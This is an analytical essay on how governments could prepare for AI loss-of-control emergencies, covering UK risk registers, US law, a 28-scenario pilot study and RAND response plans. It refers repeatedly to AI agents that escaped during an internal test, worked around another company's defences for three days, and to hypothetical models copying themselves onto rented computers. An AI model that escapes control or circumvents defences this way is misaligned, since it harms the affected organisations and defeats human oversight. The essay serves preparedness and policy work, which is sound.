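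Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* argues that more urgent harms from AI should come first. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the Code's first draft, made a related argument well before OpenAI's agents attacked the company. It called for the Code to cover harms backed by solid evidence, such as wrong decisions about people's benefits, or failures on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage when companies rely on AI to write software for critical systems.

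Neither is among the four risks that every signatory must assess, although a developer could still identify either under the broader types. Chin's six risks have a similar gap. Both lists give little space to AI that simply performs poorly, which supports the critics. The fault-tree experiment also supports them, because people in it gave too little weight to causes they couldn't see.

Detail also makes a scenario feel more likely, even though each added step lowers its probability. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the previous ones, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance. Catastrophe could still be likely, because many other scenarios could end the same way, but planners shouldn't judge the danger by how convincing one scenario is.

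Some evidence suggests that warnings about extinction do not distract people from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, reading such warnings made participants more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about harms such as bias and false information. However, the experiments measured only worry, and it is harder to fund work on both problems from one budget than to worry about both.

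Vermeer's reply deals with budgets more directly. He argues in Scientific American that responsible ways of developing AI reduce the risk of smaller, more certain harms as well as extinction. This is true of only some preparations. The backup systems that RAND's participants wanted would help after an ordinary software failure, but a private channel to China about rogue AI probably wouldn't. Planners could pair every catastrophe scenario with a more ordinary one, in which the same systems fail by accident for two days, and first fund whatever helps in both.

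### Harms that arrive without a crisis

The other objection is that exercises and warning signs suit sudden events. In The Robot Insurgency, people die in the first turn and only a week passes between turns. A gradual change, such as a hospital's doctors overruling its software slightly less often than they did last year, would not prompt a meeting of the president's advisers. The EU's Code also favors sudden events to some extent. Chin notes that high speed is among the characteristics it uses to select systemic risks, though it also considers whether a harm builds up or is hard to reverse.

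Some people who design exercises take the slow danger from AI seriously. At a panel covered by The Debrief, Benjamin Boudreaux, who helped write the Robot Insurgency report, said that people could lose what matters without dying, if they stopped engaging in meaningful activity and lost their connection to one another. It is hard to see how an exercise played in turns could represent such a gradual loss.

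Written scenarios can describe slow change, as the Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy does. In it, people approve the big decisions but override AI "less and less", so their influence gradually declines. The scenario's world scores 4 out of 5 for security. Its AI systems mostly follow instructions, so an official who watched only for disobedient AI would miss this decline.

Slow change can still be measured. Suppose software recommends chlorine doses to the water company's staff 1,000 times a year. At first, 10 recommendations a year are wrong and the staff catch nine, so one bad dose reaches the water. Some years later, the software makes only four mistakes a year, but the staff have stopped checking closely and catch just one. Three bad doses now reach the water, so the public is worse off even though the software has improved. The company's records show only that staff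 intervene less often, which managers could easily take as good news.

The planner can find out by slipping a few wrong recommendations into a simulator and counting how many the staff notice. If they catch fewer than eight in ten, say, the company could require them to run the works by hand one day a month until they improve. This kind of signpost, a rate rather than an event, works for a single skill in a single company. For a whole country, it is much harder to say how much influence people should keep over credit, medicine or law, and each reduction in that influence may save money or lives.

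RAND could also adapt its exercise by leaving five years between turns instead of one week, so that participants face the consequences of what they delegated earlier. Or an exercise could begin at the end of the slow process, when the software fails and the people who once knew how to do the work have retired. Participants would then have a crisis to respond to, and could work back to the year when keeping those skills would still have been inexpensive.

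Even a well-designed exercise needs the right participants. A sudden loss of control would probably begin at one developer, which regulators can inspect. A gradual loss of human influence would happen across thousands of organisations that buy AI, each with good reasons to rely on it. The Code's safety chapter applies to the companies that build the most advanced models, but not to, for example, a water company that stops teaching its staff to run the pumps by hand.

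## Turning AI scenarios into government preparations

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July, the day after OpenAI's agents finished attacking Hugging Face and two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Officials could not have included the attack, but they already had warnings about events like it. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had spoken of AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control", according to a House of Lords Library briefing. The Government Office for Science had also just published five AI scenarios, including one in which operators sometimes lose control of their systems.

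### AI as a chronic risk

British officials divide national risks into acute and chronic. Acute risks are events that need a sudden emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, while chronic risks do their damage gradually over many years. In its guide to the register, the UK government gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It also says AI makes cyber attacks worse, because AI can automate them and lets less skilled people carry them out. None of the significant acute risks in the guide begins with an AI system acting on its own.

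In February 2026, an MP asked Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, whether the next register would include loss of control. He replied that the 2025 register already listed AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Some officials have therefore thought about the problem, but the science department's register appears to be internal, so it is of little use to a council or a water company.

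Whether a risk is labelled acute or chronic affects how the government prepares for it. An acute risk gets an impact score, a reasonable worst-case scenario and a department that has to plan the response. Officials use a separate method for chronic risks, and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) describes 26 of them. Departments do have to show how chronic risks, such as AI, could worsen acute ones. Officials who plan for cyber attacks on water companies should therefore consider a hacker who uses AI, but they may never consider an attack that an AI system starts on its own.

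In an August 2026 pilot study of AI preparedness, Mengesha and colleagues partly blame the two-year horizon and minimum likelihood used in the classified assessment behind the register. But the two-year horizon now applies only to attacks, and an unintended loss of control would presumably count as an accident. They also point out that some forecasts put the likelihood of an AI catastrophe well above the minimum. The rules would therefore probably allow an acute AI risk if a department proposed one.

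Officials have good reason to call some of AI's effects chronic, such as a slow loss of human influence over decisions, but the attack on Hugging Face took three days. They could list AI's chronic and acute risks separately, as they do with climate change, which is on the chronic list while floods and heatwaves have their own acute entries.

### What the National Capabilities Assessment tested

The National Capabilities Assessment is an internal review of how well the British government could respond to its worst-case scenarios. According to the Cabinet Office, the 2026 edition covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time a dedicated team challenged the results, with help from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office says the government is now dealing with the "systemic findings", but does not say what they were.

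Mengesha and colleagues call this assessment the only current way for Britain to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. It can serve that purpose only if someone writes an AI scenario, because the assessors measure capabilities against the reasonable worst-case scenarios that officials write for acute risks. The Cabinet Office doesn't mention an AI scenario in its account of the 2026 assessment.

The government can answer that it prepares for the consequences that many risks share. This is a good answer for much of the damage an AI system might do. If AI agents stopped a city's water pumps, residents would need the same water tankers as after a flood.

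General emergency preparations are less useful for jobs that only an AI emergency would create. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Someone would have to detect it, take charge of the response, and have the legal power to make the computers' owners switch them off, none of which people practise in flood exercises.

### The American law of 2022

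Congress took a broader approach in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022, which required the Department of Homeland Security to assess dangers that could set back civilisation. According to PolicyRisk, an unofficial guide to legislation, the Act calls for probability estimates over the next 30 years, whereas most emergency law covers only the current planning period.

RAND carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024. It covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the following decade.

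The Act also requires the department to add an annex to each of the main federal emergency plans, with a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe (*6 U.S.C. § 824*). The strategy must cover people's basic needs and coordination with states, tribes, companies and charities. These annexes could have turned RAND's list of dangers into preparations that would help with several of them. It is unclear from public documents whether the department wrote them.

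FEMA, which would do much of this work, has an uncertain future. On the fourth day of his second term, President Trump called for an end to the agency in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). Another Congressional Research Service report, *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*, discusses whether FEMA will still be able to coordinate the federal response to major incidents. It covers incidents outside the Stafford Act, the law behind most presidential disaster declarations, and an AI emergency that did little physical damage might well be one of them.

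More recent American work on AI has focused on finding dangerous models before release. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. The scheme might not have helped in July, when AI agents escaped during an internal test.

### A pilot with 28 scenarios

Mengesha and four colleagues tried to work out what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis, without first deciding which crisis was most likely. They had no direct funding. They chose four kinds of crisis and described each with three questions that have two possible answers:

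| Kind of crisis | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI in few hands or many? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Is the AI in few hands or many? |
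| AI and cyber attacks | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the AI in few hands or many? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three such questions give eight combinations for each kind of crisis, or 32 in all, but the full grid has only 28 scenarios, and one of the charts counts 29. Mengesha and colleagues don't explain the difference. They took every scenario from published sources, which may not cover every combination. Some combinations may also make little sense. For example, it is hard to think of a biological disaster that someone both intends and has the authority to cause, except in a state weapons programme.

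Planners should list the missing combinations and explain why each is missing. An impossible combination doesn't matter, but one that is missing only because nobody has written about it may be what they are looking for.

The team then listed 65 capabilities. Each combines an action with a target, such as containing an AI system in the places where customers use it. For every scenario, a rater answers five questions about each capability:

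| Test | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it improve the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm would using it cause? | 1 to 3 |

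A capability's rating can depend on when it is used, so the raters divide each scenario into steps. They rate each capability at the first step where it is needed, a well-meaning government would know to use it, and it could still reach its target. The scales are coarse because a small team can rank capabilities roughly more reliably than it can score each one precisely.

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the team rated each at most twice. With 28 scenarios, that amounts to 364 of the 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario, or a fifth. Mengesha and colleagues say they ran out of working hours and describe the results as illustrations of what the method could produce.

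In those results, governments were least able to improvise in loss-of-control crises. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could put together in time was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biology and 36% for cyber attacks. This order is plausible, since health services already deal with outbreaks, and police and security agencies with hackers.

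The team also ranked the capabilities under five rules that a government might adopt. One rule allows only measures that do little harm to third parties, and another covers only scenarios that threaten human survival. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore begin preparing before deciding which risks it is willing to take.

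Four of the five rules count any capability that is at least partly effective, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The fifth counts only capabilities with a major effect, and it gives a different order. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counts in 4% of scenarios (about one of the 28), while containing AI systems where customers use them counts in 32% (nine). Coordination seems to help a little in many crises but to have a major effect in very few.

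### Are 12 of the 13 capabilities really indispensable?

In the pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities. Biological scenarios generally required far fewer, and one about a race to build artificial general intelligence required none. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing", which would make partial preparations for loss of control nearly worthless.

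The count depends heavily on how the team divided up the work. Under the team's rules, a capability is necessary if the response would fail without it, or without other measures that depend on it. Delivering water to a hospital, for example, takes a tanker, a driver, fuel and a place to fill up, and all four are necessary. If a planner splits "driver" into hiring, training and calling out the driver, the count rises from four out of four to six out of six, although the job is the same.

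The choice of scenarios also raised the count, because the team took the more severe one when several fitted a combination. Twelve is the highest count for any scenario, not the average. Each capability had at most two ratings, so one rater who was too quick to say "necessary" could change that figure substantially.

Even if all 12 are necessary for complete success, a government that has six of them may still limit the damage. A city with tankers but no good way to warn households is better off than a city with neither. Raters in the pilot judged the capabilities one at a time, so their ratings can't show how much a partial set is worth. The pilot also provides no evidence about the other 52, so the number of indispensable capabilities could be as low as 12 or higher than 60.

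A larger study would need thousands of judgements. Mengesha and colleagues tried using language models as raters, but say researchers must first check the models' ratings against those of human experts. A smaller next step would be to give ten officials the same three scenarios and see whether they agree on what is necessary. If they disagree widely, it would be pointless to fill in the rest of the grid before rewriting the questions.

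### What the response plans have in common

Other researchers have studied loss of control in more depth but have not covered the other kinds of crisis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, recommends ways to detect and contain such incidents. According to Gruetzemacher, Benjamin Boudreaux, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, also writing for RAND, followed in October with a case for urgent planning and an initial outline, mostly about institutions and governance.

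They broadly agree that governments should settle who does what before an incident, but differ on the details:

| | What should be ready | Who should be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | A shared definition, rules for raising the alarm, regular exercises, protected channels for whistleblowers | Developers for escalation and containment; governments for reporting rules and information sharing |
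| Gruetzemacher | Automatic cut-offs for accidents, graded emergency measures for hostile systems, supplies that survive a shutdown | National security authorities for the most drastic measures |
| Mengesha and colleagues | A lead institution for each kind of crisis, working contacts with AI companies and allies | No particular body |

They define loss of control differently. Gruetzemacher includes only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which would exclude the July attack. Somani and colleagues include any failure of human oversight with potentially catastrophic results. Stix and colleagues, whose 2025 playbook sorted scenarios by severity, found that even the two most widely backed definitions conflict. The European Union's definition allows for recovery, while the International AI Safety Report's implies that there is no clear way to regain control.

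The official who has to decide whether emergency powers apply needs to know when the plan starts. Starting only when recovery looks impossible is too late, but people will soon ignore a plan that starts with every odd laboratory result. Governments already use several levels of warning for floods and could do the same for AI, with a phone call at the lowest level and a meeting of ministers at the highest.

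Gruetzemacher would also handle accidents differently from hostile systems. For accidents, automatic cut-offs would work like trading halts when share prices fall too fast. For a system that deliberately resists control, people would authorise stronger measures step by step. The distinction is sensible in principle, but responders may not know which kind of incident they face. OpenAI's agents did not appear to be trying to harm Hugging Face, yet they worked around its defences. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification to others, so a government using the framework would still need first steps that suit both kinds of incident.

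Gruetzemacher's most useful proposal concerns the harm that the response itself could cause. Ministers are more likely to shut down networks or power in time if they know that hospitals, food supplies and other essential services can cope. A water company that can run its pumps by hand therefore keeps the city supplied and also makes it easier for a minister to disconnect the region's control systems.

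### Who would be in charge?

In Britain, the department that deals with a subject day to day usually leads the response to an emergency in that area. In an AI emergency, departments could disagree about who should lead. The science department is responsible for AI policy, but other departments are responsible for water, energy and policing, and AI agents that spread between companies could affect all of them.

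An MP asked the science department how the government coordinates departments' preparations for a loss of control over AI. In March 2026 the junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied by describing research, including work at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for keeping AI systems within their intended goals (Parallel Parliament). The research may help prevent an incident, but Narayan did not name anyone who would coordinate the response to one. Mengesha and colleagues also found no body responsible for working out what AI capabilities the country needs across departments.

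Naming a lead department in advance would take very few resources. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took an action about every 22 seconds, so they could have taken roughly 3,900 more actions during a day spent deciding who was in charge.

Laws that require companies to report incidents don't solve this problem. California's law has applied since January 2026 and covers loss of control, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws rely on whoever receives the report being able to act on it. A state office that gets a report on Friday evening needs someone on duty who can understand it and a list of people to call.

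### What AI companies are rehearsing

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers were privately preparing for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyber attack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), Ya Libnan's republication of the report, says the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives expect no regulation to pass for now, but want to influence the laws Congress would consider after a disaster.

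OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios and said it did not treat them as inevitable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's exercises may include the practical work that Somani and colleagues recommend, such as deciding who raises the alarm and how to contain a system. The published accounts give no details of such work and do not mention any government or utility taking part.

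Companies have an obvious interest in planning for the politics of a disaster, but lawmakers who have prepared nothing may depend on the companies' proposals in the week afterwards, when they have least time to check them. Governments could draft their own emergency legislation now, as British officials did for an influenza pandemic before Covid-19.

Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. They may know of problems that outsiders don't, but the insiders were unnamed and "major" is vague. Writing down now what would count as major would make the prediction easier to check in October 2027.

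### Should governments deal with observed harms first?

Critics of this kind of planning say that governments should spend their limited time on harms that are already happening, such as fraud, deepfakes and cyberattacks. In a recent campaign against South Korean financial companies, a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. Narayan took a related position, saying that the government would legislate on the basis of evidence where serious gaps exist.

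Critics can point out that probabilities for AI catastrophes are very uncertain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance at 10 to 20%, but told CNN that anybody who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports. Experienced planners are also scarce, so a large AI programme could displace other work, as Brexit planning displaced British pandemic work.

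However, a limited loss of control has been an observed harm since July. Some preparations would help with both kinds of problem. Officials who know whom to call at each AI company could use the same contacts for a bank theft and for an escaped agent. Mengesha and colleagues describe naming a lead institution and checking such contacts as relatively budget-neutral.

Their reply works much better for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Suppose that an AI emergency would cost a country £10 billion. A lead department, a contact list and a yearly exercise together cost £500,000 a year and would reduce the damage by 1%, or £100 million. They are worth paying for if such an emergency happens more often than once every 200 years. A permanent response team costs £50 million a year and would reduce the damage by 10%, or £1 billion. It is worth paying for only if the emergency happens more often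 than once every 20 years, and the critics can reasonably ask for better evidence that it does.

A government could adopt the cheap measures now and decide in advance what would justify the team. The pilot does not help with that decision, because its method leaves out triggers. One possible trigger is a developer discovering that its agents have escaped and that it can't stop them without outside help. In July OpenAI began shutting its agents down within hours of the alert on its own network, so this trigger would not yet have been met.
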